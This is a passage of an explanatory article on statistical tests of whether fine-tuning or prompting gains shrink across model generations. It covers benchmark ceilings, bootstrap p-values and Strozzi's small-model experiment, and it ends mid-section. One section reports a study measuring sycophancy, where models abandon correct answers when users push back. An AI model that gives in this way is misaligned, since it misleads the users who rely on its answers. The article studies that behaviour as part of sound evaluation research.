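# Testing for benchmark saturation by comparing fine-tuning gains across model generations

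## Benchmarks, fine-tuning gains and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with rules for marking the answers, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. For example, the widely used GSM8K benchmark tests models on 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems. When every answer is either right or wrong, researchers usually summarize the results as a pass rate, the share of tasks the model gets right.

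Researchers use benchmarks to judge methods as well as models. They run the same model with and without a method, such as extra training or a more elaborate prompt, and compare the pass rates. Sometimes the method helps a newer model less than it helped an older one. The newer model may already score so high that the benchmark has little room to show an improvement, or the method may really do less for a better model. The difference may also be luck, since a few hundred tasks give only a rough measurement. A simple resampling test checks whether luck could explain the difference, but it provides only indirect evidence about the other two explanations.

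Fine-tuning means training an existing model, called the base model, further on examples of the behaviour its developers want. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of weights, so many developers use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Edward Hu and colleagues published the technique in 2022.

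### Gain, ceiling and headroom

Suppose a benchmark's answer key is wrong for four of its 100 tasks, so correct answers to those four always fail. Two models are tested on it before and after fine-tuning.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate before fine-tuning | 70% | 86% |
| Pass rate after fine-tuning | 80% | 92% |
| Gain | 10 points | 6 points |
| Headroom before fine-tuning | 26 points | 10 points |
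| Headroom after fine-tuning | 16 points | 4 points |

The gain is the pass rate with an intervention minus the pass rate without it, for one model on one set of tasks. The fine-tuning gain is the gain when the intervention is fine-tuning and the prompt stays the same. The ceiling is the highest score the benchmark allows in practice, which here is 96%, and headroom is the ceiling minus a model's score. Shrinkage is the older model's gain minus the newer model's gain, so it is positive when the gain fell. Here it is 10 − 6 = 4 points.

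With fine-tuning, the older model gained ten of the 26 points available to it, and the newer model gained six of ten. The newer model could have matched the older one's gain only by passing every sound task on the benchmark. Its raw gain was smaller, but it gained a larger share of the points available to it.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The tasks come from real software projects, which left some of them too strict, too vague or misleading, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. If no legitimate solution could pass any of the broken tasks, the highest achievable score would be about 70%, and a model scoring 68% would have almost no room to improve while appearing to have plenty.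 Mathematics benchmarks also contain errors. A June 2026 update to FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems, addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

### Sampling error

The 100 tasks on a benchmark matter mainly as a sample of some wider skill. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds the statistics of AI evaluation on this idea, treating the questions as a random draw from an infinite, unseen population of possible questions. A different draw would have given a somewhat different pass rate, and this variation is called sampling error.

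The standard error measures the typical size of the sampling error in a pass rate. For a pass rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The older model in the example passed 80 of 100 tasks after fine-tuning, so its standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04, or four percentage points. Four times as many tasks would halve the standard error.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, so here it runs from roughly 72% to 88%. If researchers drew many benchmarks from the same population and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's true pass rate. *evalci* (2026), the paper behind a software package for such calculations, warns that even on a few thousand items, a two-point gap between models is often within the noise. The four-point shrinkage in the example is weak evidence because it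 depends on four pass rates from only 100 tasks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been included. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions were selected. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, notes that two models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Testing whether a method's gain has faded in general, and not only on the benchmark's own questions, requires the wider interval.

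A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. A fair coin lands heads eight or more times in ten tosses about 5.5% of the time, so someone who suspected a bias towards heads and got eight heads in ten tosses would report p = 0.055. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this result just misses the threshold. That does not show that the coin is fair, nor does it mean that the probability of the coin being fair is 0.055.

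The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula. A computer can assemble a thousand imitation benchmarks by drawing tasks at random from the original, with some tasks repeated and others left out. The spread of scores across the imitations approximates the spread researchers would see if they could write a thousand new benchmarks. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average over many questions, where the formula is enough, and reserves it for more complicated sampling schemes or quantities. If the original tasks are a poor sample of the skill, the imitations will be too.

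### What people mean by saturation

"Saturated" often means only that scores are high. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of benchmark scores from 2020 to 2025, sets the saturation threshold at 90%. Several leading models have passed that threshold on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores reported for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, but cautions that developers may drop a benchmark because of cost or positioning. A fixed threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the highest achievable score. A model at 90% can gain ten more points on a flawless benchmark, but only one if faulty tasks cap the score at 91%.

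Other researchers call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer distinguish the best models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* switches to this meaning a few lines later, where it treats a benchmark as saturated when the standard deviation of scores among models of the same period approaches zero. One example is CORE-Bench v1.1, which has 39 tasks in which an AI agent must reproduce the results of a scientific paper from its code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the top agent passed all 39, while several others tied at 97.4%, one task fewer. The 95% interval around 97.4% runs from 86.8% to 99.5%. The interval for an agent at 92.3% extends up to 97.3%, so even a gap of three tasks is weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

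The loss of resolution also affects comparisons between methods. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of ways to describe users to an AI planning system, ran five comparisons between methods on each of three models. All five were statistically significant on Llama 3.3 70B, three on GPT-4o, and two on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three models. The ceiling most clearly explains two of the three nonsignificant results on Claude, because both methods in those comparisons earned perfect marks on a majority, or nearly a majority, of tasks.

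*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top-performing models are statistically indistinguishable and their performance is approaching the benchmark's ceiling, as inferred from observed scores. If the models are indistinguishable but still well below the ceiling, the benchmark is *stagnated*. Matching human performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for saturation, since models can pass the human score and remain easy to rank.

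The distinction matters because stagnation can end. Models may cluster at 40% because they all lack some ability, because the measurement is too noisy to separate them, or because of some artifact in the tasks, and a new kind of model can break the tie. Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, as an example in their slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. A new model cannot break a tie near the true ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that the two cases are hard to tell apart in practice because good estimates of the noise and the ceiling are rare. Using an index of how tightly the top scores cluster, they found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 text benchmarks.

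"Saturation" is used even more loosely for a method that no longer helps newer models. This sense is the closest to a shrinking gain, and it can apply when scores are far below any ceiling. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026) tested several prompting techniques on pairs of older and newer models, using 195 programming tasks. Averaged over three runs, few-shot prompting, which adds worked examples to the prompt, raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's total by about eight tasks and GPT-4o's by only about two. Lack of room for improvement cannot explain the smaller gain, because both models passed only about 43% of attempts across all the prompts, and GPT-4o had reached 51.6% with few-shot prompting on the same tasks in an earlier study. The gain did not shrink in every pair. The same examples lowered Qwen2's total by about four tasks but raised that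 of its successor, Qwen2.5, by between one and two.

Results near the ceiling are harder to interpret. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) compared a plain instruction to reason step by step with a stricter prompt that also forbade outside knowledge and common sense. On GSM8K, the strict prompt scored higher than the plain one with GPT-4o (97% against 93%) but lower with GPT-5 (94.0% against 96.4%). The GPT-4o comparison used only 100 problems, so the four-point lead is a difference of four problems. If the reversal is real, saturation cannot explain it, because a ceiling can shrink a gain towards zero but cannot make a helpful method harmful. Khan's explanation is that rules which had kept GPT-4o from making unwarranted assumptions led GPT-5 to read the problems too literally.

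### Why a smaller gain matters

A saturated benchmark can no longer show progress among the best models. If the benchmark is sound, saturation may mean that models have mastered the task, but it also removes a measure that people both inside and outside the laboratories rely on. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) points to safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and to policies for the most advanced models. Both lose a source of evidence when scores no longer distinguish between models.

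The usual response is to replace the benchmark with a harder one, which Nadgir and colleagues call "retire-and-replace". This is expensive and can go wrong. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the successor to SWE-bench Verified, which the company considered contaminated. Less than five months later, the audit found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. An old benchmark may also still reveal differences between models that its scores no longer show. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, an AI judge compared models' transcripts on tasks they had all solved. Its comparisons predicted the models' ability on harder tasks with about a fifth of the error of a baseline that used only the saturated scores.

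Developers may care more about whether fine-tuning is worth its cost. It requires examples, computing time and new testing, and developers have to repeat the work when a new base model arrives. If the gain has vanished, the expense may no longer be justified. On some tasks it clearly still is. In *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (2026), where models label the grammar in short utterances, fine-tuning raised the precision (the share of labels that were correct) of the small model Qwen3.5-4B from below 10% to above 90% on one measure. The much larger GPT-5.6 Sol, using only a prompt, scored just below 89%.

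The right response to a smaller gain depends on its cause. It makes sense to switch to a harder benchmark and keep fine-tuning if the current one is saturated, but to keep the benchmark and save the money spent on fine-tuning if the method has stopped helping. A drop that is only sampling error justifies neither change. Strozzi (2026), in *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, used a bootstrap to test whether a drop in gain between two fine-tuned models was more than sampling error.

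The analyst takes each model's task-by-task results, with and without the intervention, and draws thousands of bootstrap samples of tasks for each model. In every round, the analyst computes each model's gain and subtracts the newer model's from the older model's. The share of rounds in which the difference is zero or negative serves as the p-value. A small p-value means that chance in the selection of benchmark tasks is a poor explanation for the newer model's smaller gain.

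## The hypothesis and the experiment that tested it

Strozzi, who works in applied mathematics at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, mainly wanted to know whether training a small model on worked examples of a written procedure teaches it to follow such procedures, or only to write answers that look as if it had followed one. Saturation became relevant because the larger of his two best models gained less from the procedures than the smaller one did.

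### How the experiment worked

The benchmark covers 40 reasoning skills, such as recognizing a false dilemma, avoiding base-rate neglect and reasoning about space. Claude Opus 4.7, a large model from Anthropic, turned a description of each skill into a procedure with ordered steps, advice on when to use it, constraints and worked examples. Opus then wrote 15 tasks for each skill. Strozzi used 400 of these 600 for training and the other 200, five per skill, for testing. About 61% of the tasks are yes-or-no questions, and the rest require a single word, a ranking or a free answer.

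Opus solved the 400 training tasks with the relevant procedure in its prompt. An AI judge marked the solutions, and the 353 that passed became the training set. Each training example consists of a task, its procedure and Opus's worked solution.

Strozzi used LoRA to fine-tune three Qwen3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights (0.8B, 2B and 4B). All three trained on the same 353 examples, but he let LoRA add more weights to the larger models, so the training was similar across sizes but not identical.

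Strozzi had each model answer all 200 test tasks twice, once with only general instructions and once with the matching procedure added to the prompt. Strozzi also ran this test on the base models before fine-tuning. The models always generated the most likely next word or part of a word.

He originally scored most tasks with a program that looked for a final line in a fixed format, but it failed many correct answers that lacked the line. He then had Opus mark every answer. The figures below use Opus's marks except where the text mentions the original scoring.

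| Pass rate on 200 tasks | Without procedure | With procedure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B, before fine-tuning | 66.5% | 59.0% | −7.5 points |
| 0.8B, after fine-tuning | 71.0% | 70.5% | −0.5 |
| 2B, before fine-tuning | 75.5% | 81.5% | +6.0 |
| 2B, after fine-tuning | 81.5% | 91.5% | +10.0 |
| 4B, before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 84.0% | −1.0 |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 92.0% | 98.5% | +6.5 |
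| Claude Haiku 4.5 (not fine-tuned) | 95.5% | 98.5% | +3.0 |

For reference, Strozzi tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic. With the procedure in the prompt, it passed 197 of the 200 tasks, the same number as the fine-tuned 4B model.

In the saturation test, the "older model" is the fine-tuned 2B model, which Strozzi labels v1.9, and the "newer model" is the fine-tuned 4B model, labelled v2.0. These terms are loose, because the two models belong to the same family and differ in size. The 4B model is like a successor only in that it is more capable.

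Gains on real successors can be larger or smaller than on the earlier models. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 87 longer tasks with and without packages of expert instructions and files. Strozzi followed that paper's format when he had the procedures written. In one piece of agent software, OpenHands, the packages raised the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.7 by 11.1 points and that of Claude Opus 4.8 by 8.4. But MiniMax M2.7 gained 16.8 points and the later MiniMax M3 gained 23.3.

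A ceiling is unlikely to explain the smaller gain on Opus 4.8, because its best score was 54.1% and every task on the benchmark has a reference solution that passes. The choice of software also affected the gain more than the choice of release did, since Opus 4.7 gained 18.2 points when Li and colleagues ran it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software. A comparison between generations therefore has to keep everything except the model the same.

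### Three gains from the same results

Whether the gain shrank between Strozzi's 2B and 4B models depends on which gain one means. His pass rates yield at least three.

The procedure gain, which Strozzi writes as Δ, is the gain from adding the written procedure to the prompt. The fine-tuned 2B model scores 81.5% without the procedure and 91.5% with it, so its procedure gain is 10.0 points. The 2B model's fine-tuning gain, measured with the procedure in the prompt both before and after training, is also 10.0 points, because the base model with the procedure happened to score 81.5% too. The lift is the procedure gain after fine-tuning minus the procedure gain before it, which for the 2B model is 10.0 − 6.0 = 4.0 points.

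| Gain, in percentage points | 2B | 4B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure gain, after fine-tuning | 10.0 | 6.5 | −3.5 |
| Fine-tuning gain, with procedure | 10.0 | 14.5 | +4.5 |
| Fine-tuning gain, without procedure | 6.0 | 7.0 | +1.0 |
| Lift | 4.0 | 7.5 | +3.5 |

Only the procedure gain fell from the 2B model to the 4B model. Fine-tuning raised the 4B model's scores more under both prompts, and the lift nearly doubled. Someone who read only the first row might look for a harder benchmark, but the other rows give no reason to.

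The procedure gain after fine-tuning equals the procedure gain before it plus the lift, which is 6.0 + 4.0 = 10.0 points for the 2B model and −1.0 + 7.5 = 6.5 points for the 4B model. Before fine-tuning, the procedure gain was already 7.0 points lower on the 4B model. The larger lift at 4B halved that difference, leaving the 3.5 points that Strozzi went on to test. In these figures, the whole drop comes from how the two base models responded to the procedures.

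A developer who already has a fine-tuned model can use the procedure gain to decide whether to keep putting long procedures in its prompt. The fine-tuning gain helps someone decide whether to pay for fine-tuning at all. Strozzi cared most about the lift because it bears on his original question. A model that had learned only the expected shape of an answer should improve about equally with and without the procedure, so its procedure gain would stay about the same.

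The lift can mislead when fine-tuning damages a model. In one of several variations on the 0.8B model, Strozzi retrained the top six layers in full instead of using LoRA. Under the original scoring, the procedure gain went from −11.5 points to +15.0, a lift of 26.5 points and by far the largest in the experiment. But the pass rate with the procedure rose by only 10.5 points, from 51.0% to 61.5%. The other 16 points of lift came from a drop in the pass rate without the procedure, from 62.5% to 46.5%. The retrained model made up a procedure when the prompt didn't include one, because it had learned to treat every prompt as containing one.

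Strozzi tested only whether the procedure gain, meaning how much a fine-tuned model benefits from written procedures, shrank between two models. That test gave a p-value of 0.191. He did not test whether fine-tuning achieved less on the larger model, and his figures suggest it achieved more. The procedure gain also did not decline steadily with size. It was −0.5 points at 0.8B, 10.0 at 2B and 6.5 at 4B, so comparing the two smaller models would have shown a steep rise.

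### Stating the hypotheses

A significance test needs two competing hypotheses. Let D be the shrinkage in the models' true gains. Results on the 200 tasks give only an estimate of D.

- Null hypothesis (H₀): the older model's gain is at most as large as the newer model's, so D ≤ 0.
- Alternative hypothesis (H₁): the older model's gain is larger, so D > 0.

The null hypothesis, H₀, is that the gain has stayed the same or grown. It stands unless the data make it implausible, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims that the gain has shrunk. This seems right if the claim could lead people to abandon a benchmark.

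This test is one-sided, so it can detect only a smaller gain on the newer model. A much larger gain on that model would produce a p-value near 1. Analysts have to choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing it afterward to match the results gives about half the p-value of a two-sided test. For Strozzi's main result, the two-sided p-value would be roughly 0.38. His hypothesis does have a natural direction, since saturation can only make a gain smaller.

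"The gain shrank" is also a weaker claim than it may sound, and people easily confuse it with two others.

One is that the gain vanished, meaning the newer model's gain is about zero. A gain that falls from 20 points to 15 has shrunk, but the method is still well worth using. If the gain goes from two points to zero, it has vanished, although D is only two. In Strozzi's experiment, the procedure gain clearly did not vanish. The fine-tuned 4B model gained 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from 3.0 to 10.5 and a p-value of 0.00098, so the gain is very unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of tasks.

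To show that an effect has vanished, rather than just fail to find it, a researcher has to say in advance how small an effect would count as nothing, and then show that the true effect is probably smaller than that. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) did this in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, while checking a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to drop a correct answer when the user objects. They moved an instruction about answer format from the user's objection into the original question and measured how much this changed the rate at which the model gave in. On Qwen3-4B, across 196 free-form questions, the rate changed by 0.7 points. They had set a margin of 4.5 points beforehand, and they found the effect was within it (p = 0.0415). On a smaller multiple-choice set, the same model's rate changed by 7.8 points, and they could use only a margin of 15.2 points. They reported that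 result as unresolved, not as an absence of effect.

The other claim is that the gain shrank by more than some margin that matters in practice. Suppose a laboratory will pay for a new benchmark only if the gain has fallen by more than five points. Its null hypothesis should be D ≤ 5 points, which is harder to reject than D ≤ 0. Strozzi's estimate of 3.5 points is below that margin, so it could not support paying for a new benchmark, however small its standard error. With enough tasks, even a shrinkage of half a point would be statistically significant when tested against D ≤ 0, though so small a change would rarely matter in practice.

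### Why two verdicts do not make a comparison

A significant gain on the older model and a non-significant gain on the newer one are not enough to conclude that the method has stopped working. Strozzi's results show how badly wrong that conclusion can be.

For each model he used McNemar's test, which counts only discordant tasks, those the model passes under one condition and fails under the other. If the procedure made no difference, the model should gain about as many tasks as it loses. Because he ran two tests, he also considered a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to offset the higher chance of a false positive. With two tests, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.025.

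| | 2B model | 4B model | 2B minus 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scoring: procedure gain | 7.5 points | 4.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Original scoring: p-value | 0.018 | 0.049 | 0.225 |
| Opus's marking: procedure gain | 10.0 points | 6.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Opus's marking: p-value | 0.0027 | 0.00098 | 0.191 |

Under the original scoring, the 2B model clears the corrected threshold but the 4B model does not. The direct test of the difference gives p = 0.225, with a 95% interval for D from −4.0 to 10.0 points. The data therefore give little support for saying that the gain fell, let alone that it disappeared.

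The verdicts also depend on the choice of correction and marker. Without the Bonferroni correction, both models pass at 0.05, and the same shortcut would suggest that nothing had changed. Under Opus's marking, both pass easily, and the 4B model has the smaller p-value despite its smaller gain. Anyone who read p-values as a measure of strength would conclude that the procedure worked better on the larger model. The result of the direct test changes little, from 0.225 to 0.191.

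This can happen because a p-value depends on the noise in a gain as well as its size. Under Opus's marking, the 95% interval is 12 points wide for the 2B model's gain and 7.5 points wide for the 4B model's. The 4B model's gain is smaller but further from zero relative to its uncertainty. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, illustrate this with two simulated groups that have the same average effect. The effect is significant in one group and not in the other only because the second group's results are more spread out. They recommend replacing the two tests with one that compares the effects directly.

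Statisticians have long complained about this mistake. In *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*, Gelman and Stern (2006) stress that even results that look very different may be compatible with a single underlying effect. This goes beyond the familiar complaint that significance thresholds are arbitrary because p = 0.049 and p = 0.051 are practically the same result.

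In Gelman's blog post *The difference between "statistically significant" and "not statistically significant"*, two experiments estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. The larger effect is significant (p = 0.012), but the smaller one, which equals its standard error, is not. The difference between them is 15. Because both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of the difference is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1, so the difference is barely more than one standard error and is not significant. In another post, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), he compares p = 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, with p = 0.005, which most would consider strong evidence. If two identical experiments produced these values, their estimates would differ by only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference.

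The mistake is common even in leading journals. For *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience* (2011), Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers read 513 articles from five such journals and found 157 in which the researchers could have made it. Of these, 78 used the correct test and 79 made the mistake at least once. In about a third of the 79, the three reviewers were convinced that the missing test would have been significant anyway.

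Fifteen years later, there is little sign that researchers have learned this lesson. In *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences*, Olivier, Brown and colleagues (2026) examined 200 articles with titles claiming that males and females respond differently. Only 48 supported the claim with a suitable comparison. In 111, the researchers tested each sex separately and treated a difference in significance as a difference between the sexes. In another 18, they ran the right test and reported that the result was not significant, but still claimed a difference in the title. The sample included only articles with the claim in their titles, so these figures do not apply to research in general, but they do show how persuasive it can be when one result is significant and the other is not.

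The same error is easy to make when comparing language models. Gupta and colleagues repeated their format-instruction experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, where moving the instruction lowered the rate of giving in by 5.1 points (p = 0.0025). For Qwen3-4B, the p-value was 0.49. A direct comparison on the questions the two models shared gave a difference of 6.1 points that was only just significant (p = 0.0475), which is much weaker evidence that the models differ than the separate p-values seem to provide.

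Testing the difference between models directly can also reveal more than testing each model separately. In the multiple-choice version, moving the instruction raised the rate of giving in by 19.0 points on Qwen2.5-3B, with an unimpressive p-value of 0.046, and lowered it by 7.8 points on Qwen3-4B. Because these effects were in opposite directions, they differed by 26.8 points, with a p-value of 0.0059. Gupta and colleagues base their claim on this difference and treat the result for each model as context.

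In a related version of the error, researchers start with a gap that everyone accepts and conclude that it has closed once it is no longer statistically significant. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticizes an example from research on how well models predict text in different languages. Catherine Arnett and Benjamin Bergen found that models do worse on agglutinative languages, which build words from long chains of parts, than on fusional languages, where one ending may carry several meanings. After they controlled for the amount of training data, the remaining gap had a p-value of 0.077, and they concluded that it had disappeared.

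This makes "no gap" the null hypothesis and counts a failure to reject it as a success. The usual 5% limit on false alarms then no longer protects against a false claim that the gap has closed. A stricter threshold makes that claim easier to establish, when it should make it harder. A smaller sample also makes it easier, so a researcher could make almost any method's gain seem to disappear on a new model by testing it on fewer tasks. The alternative in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* is to subtract the later gap from the earlier one and use a one-sided test of whether the difference is above zero. Strozzi's test for saturation has the same form.

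### The result and how Strozzi read it

Under Opus's marking, the procedure raised the fine-tuned 2B model's total from 163 tasks to 183, a gain of 20, and the fine-tuned 4B model's from 184 to 197, a gain of 13. The shrinkage is therefore seven tasks out of 200, or 3.5 points. Strozzi's 95% interval for D runs from −4.0 to 10.5 points, and the one-sided p-value is 0.191.

This is well short of significance at any usual threshold. The direction fits saturation, as Strozzi notes, but luck in the choice of tasks could easily explain a drop of seven tasks. The interval ranges from a large fall in the gain to a rise of a few points.

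He concluded that saturation has two components, the scores and the effect of fine-tuning, and that only the scores are saturated on this benchmark. He considers the scores saturated because the fine-tuned 4B model reached 98.5% and tied with Claude Haiku 4.5. The bigger base model alone does not explain the tie, since the 4B model scored 84.0% with the procedure before fine-tuning. He considers the effect of fine-tuning not saturated because the lift grew from 4.0 points at 2B to 7.5 at 4B. He reports no significance test for that growth, so this part of the conclusion rests on the estimates alone.

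In an earlier version of the work, Strozzi put both components under one label and claimed that fine-tuning contributes less at 4B. He later withdrew the claim, which he had made without a proper measurement of the 4B base model. The original scoring gave that model 0 out of 200 under both prompts because it reasoned to an answer but did not end on the required line. He could therefore compare only the procedure gains of the two fine-tuned models, and the gain was smaller at 4B. Opus's marking of the base model's answers later showed that the procedure slightly hurt performance at 4B before fine-tuning and helped afterwards. Fine-tuning had made a larger difference than at 2B, and the apparent decline came from the missing baseline.

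He withdrew a second claim, that the 0.8B model had learned only the format of the answers, for a similar reason. He had run the base model in different software from the fine-tuned one, and in that software the procedure appeared to raise the base model's score by 5.5 points. When he ran both models in the same software, still using the original scoring, the procedure lowered the base model's score by 11.5 points and the fine-tuned model's by 5.0, so fine-tuning had improved the procedure's effect by 6.5 points.

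He explains the remaining pattern by suggesting that fine-tuning adds most where the base model handles procedures badly. The 0.8B model seems unable to follow several steps without compounding its errors. The 4B model can often solve the task directly, and the procedure sometimes leads it away from a good answer. The lift was 7.0 points for the 0.8B model and 7.5 for the 4B model, but only 4.0 for the 2B model, which already benefited from procedures before training. With only three models, this evidence is suggestive at most, and part of the pattern could be an artifact. Calculating the lift involves subtracting the base model's procedure gain, so a base model that did badly with the procedure by chance would automatically show a larger lift.

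Strozzi makes a falsifiable prediction about 8B and 14B models. The procedures should hurt the base model less than they did at 4B, and the lift should fall back towards the level he saw at 2B. If that happened, fine-tuning would seem to be losing its effect as models improved. He would explain this by the larger base models already being able to use the procedures without the extra training, rather than by a lack of room for improvement on the benchmark.

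## Resampling each model and computing the p-value

Strozzi's p-value of 0.191 comes from a simulation that takes a few lines of code. The input is a pair of pass-or-fail outcomes for each model on each task, one without the written procedure and one with it.

1. Draw 200 tasks at random, with replacement, from the 2B model's results, keeping each task's two outcomes together.
2. Compute the 2B model's gain on those 200 draws.
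3. Make a separate draw of 200 tasks from the 4B model's results and compute its gain.
4. Subtract the 4B model's gain from the 2B model's. The result is one simulated value of the shrinkage, D.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 until there are 10,000 simulated values.
6. The p-value is the share of those values at or below zero. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile.

Suppose that in one round the 2B model's draw contains 33 tasks that it passes only with the procedure and eight that it passes only without it. Its gain is 25 tasks, or 12.5 points. If the 4B model's draw contains 11 tasks of the first kind and two of the second, its gain is nine tasks, or 4.5 points, and the simulated shrinkage is 8.0 points. In another round, the 2B model might gain 6.0 points and the 4B model 8.0. The shrinkage would be −2.0 points, so the round would count towards the p-value.

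Strozzi resampled the tasks separately for each model, although both models had answered the same 200 tasks. His test therefore doesn't account for any tendency of fine-tuning to help both models on the same tasks.

More rounds make the simulation more precise, but they can't make up for a small benchmark. *Please, Don't Forget the Difference and the Confidence Interval* (Bestgen, 2022) says a 95% interval needs 1,000 to 5,000 rounds. With 10,000 rounds, a p-value near 0.19 still varies by about 0.004 between runs. Very small p-values need more rounds because a resampled p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), where *B* is the number of rounds (*evalci*).

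The simplest method is to read the interval directly from the percentiles. Bestgen prefers a version called BCa, which corrects the percentiles for bias and skew and is fairly accurate unless the benchmark is very small.

Bestgen says that *An Empirical Investigation of Statistical Significance in NLP* (Berg-Kirkpatrick, Burkett and Klein, 2012) recommended resampling for comparing language-processing systems because it works with any measure of performance. A difference between pass rates also has a simple formula for its standard error, so readers can check Strozzi's simulation by hand.

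### Checking the result by hand

The check requires the number of discordant tasks for each model. Strozzi doesn't list them, but his McNemar tests give them away.

For the 2B model he used the version of the test with a continuity correction, whose statistic is

(|gained − lost| − 1)² / (gained + lost).

"Gained" tasks are those the model passes only with the procedure, and "lost" tasks are those it passes only without it. The model's total rose by 20, so the test statistic's numerator is 19² = 361. Strozzi reports a statistic of 9.03, and 361 / 9.03 is almost exactly 40, the number of discordant tasks. Since the net gain is 20, the model must have gained 30 tasks and lost 10.

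For the 4B model, Strozzi used the exact version of the test, which treats each discordant task as a coin toss. The model's net gain was 13 tasks, which gives a p-value of 0.0002 if it gained 13 and lost none, 0.00098 if it gained 14 and lost one, and 0.0023 if it gained 15 and lost two. Strozzi reports 0.00098.

| Tasks, under Opus's marking | 2B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Passed both with and without the procedure | 153 | 183 |
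| Gained | 30 | 14 |
| Lost | 10 | 1 |
| Failed both times | 7 | 2 |

Now score each task +1 if the model gained it, −1 if the model lost it and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gain, G. Squaring the scores turns every discordant task into a 1, so the average squared score is the share of discordant tasks. The variance of the scores is the average square minus the square of the average, and dividing by the number of tasks, *n*, gives the variance of the gain:

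variance of G = (discordant share − G²) / *n*.

For the 2B model, this is (0.20 − 0.10²) / 200 = 0.00095, whose square root is a standard error of 0.031, or 3.1 points. For the 4B model, it is (0.075 − 0.065²) / 200 = 0.00035, for a standard error of 1.9 points. This formula is correct because step 1 keeps each task's outcomes together. Drawing the outcomes with and without the procedure separately would give a standard error of 3.4 points for the 2B model, because the draws would no longer reflect that most tasks have the same outcome both times.

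The two gains are independent, so their variances add, and the standard error of D is √(0.00095 + 0.00035) = 0.036, or 3.6 points. The observed shrinkage of 3.5 points is therefore 0.97 standard errors above zero. About 17% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so p ≈ 0.17.

Some of the remaining difference from 0.191 comes from ties. D can change only in steps of one task, or half a point, but the normal curve is continuous. About 3.5% of the simulated values should be exactly zero, and step 6 counts them all. Allowing for this raises the estimate to 0.18. A program that counted only values strictly below zero would report about 0.15. The same calculation works for the original scoring, where the test results imply that the 2B model gained 25 tasks and lost 10, and the 4B model gained 13 and lost 4.

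| | Opus's marking | Original scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 2B gain | 3.1 points | 2.9 points |
| Standard error of the 4B gain | 1.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Shrinkage | 3.5 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of the shrinkage | 3.6 points | 3.6 points |
| p-value by hand, ignoring ties | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| p-value by hand, counting ties | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| p-value Strozzi reports | 0.191 | 0.225 |

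Both reported values are within two standard errors of what 10,000 rounds should produce. Under Opus's marking, the formula also gives a 95% interval of −3.6 to 10.6 points, compared with Strozzi's −4.0 to 10.5.

Most of the uncertainty about whether the gain shrank comes from uncertainty about the size of the 2B model's gain. Only 55 of the 400 pairs of outcomes are discordant, and 40 of those belong to the 2B model, which accounts for 73% of the variance of D.

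### Counting past zero or shifting to the null

A p-value is calculated assuming the null hypothesis is true, but the simulated values of D center on 3.5 points, the shrinkage Strozzi observed, rather than on the value expected under that hypothesis. Analysts deal with this in two ways.

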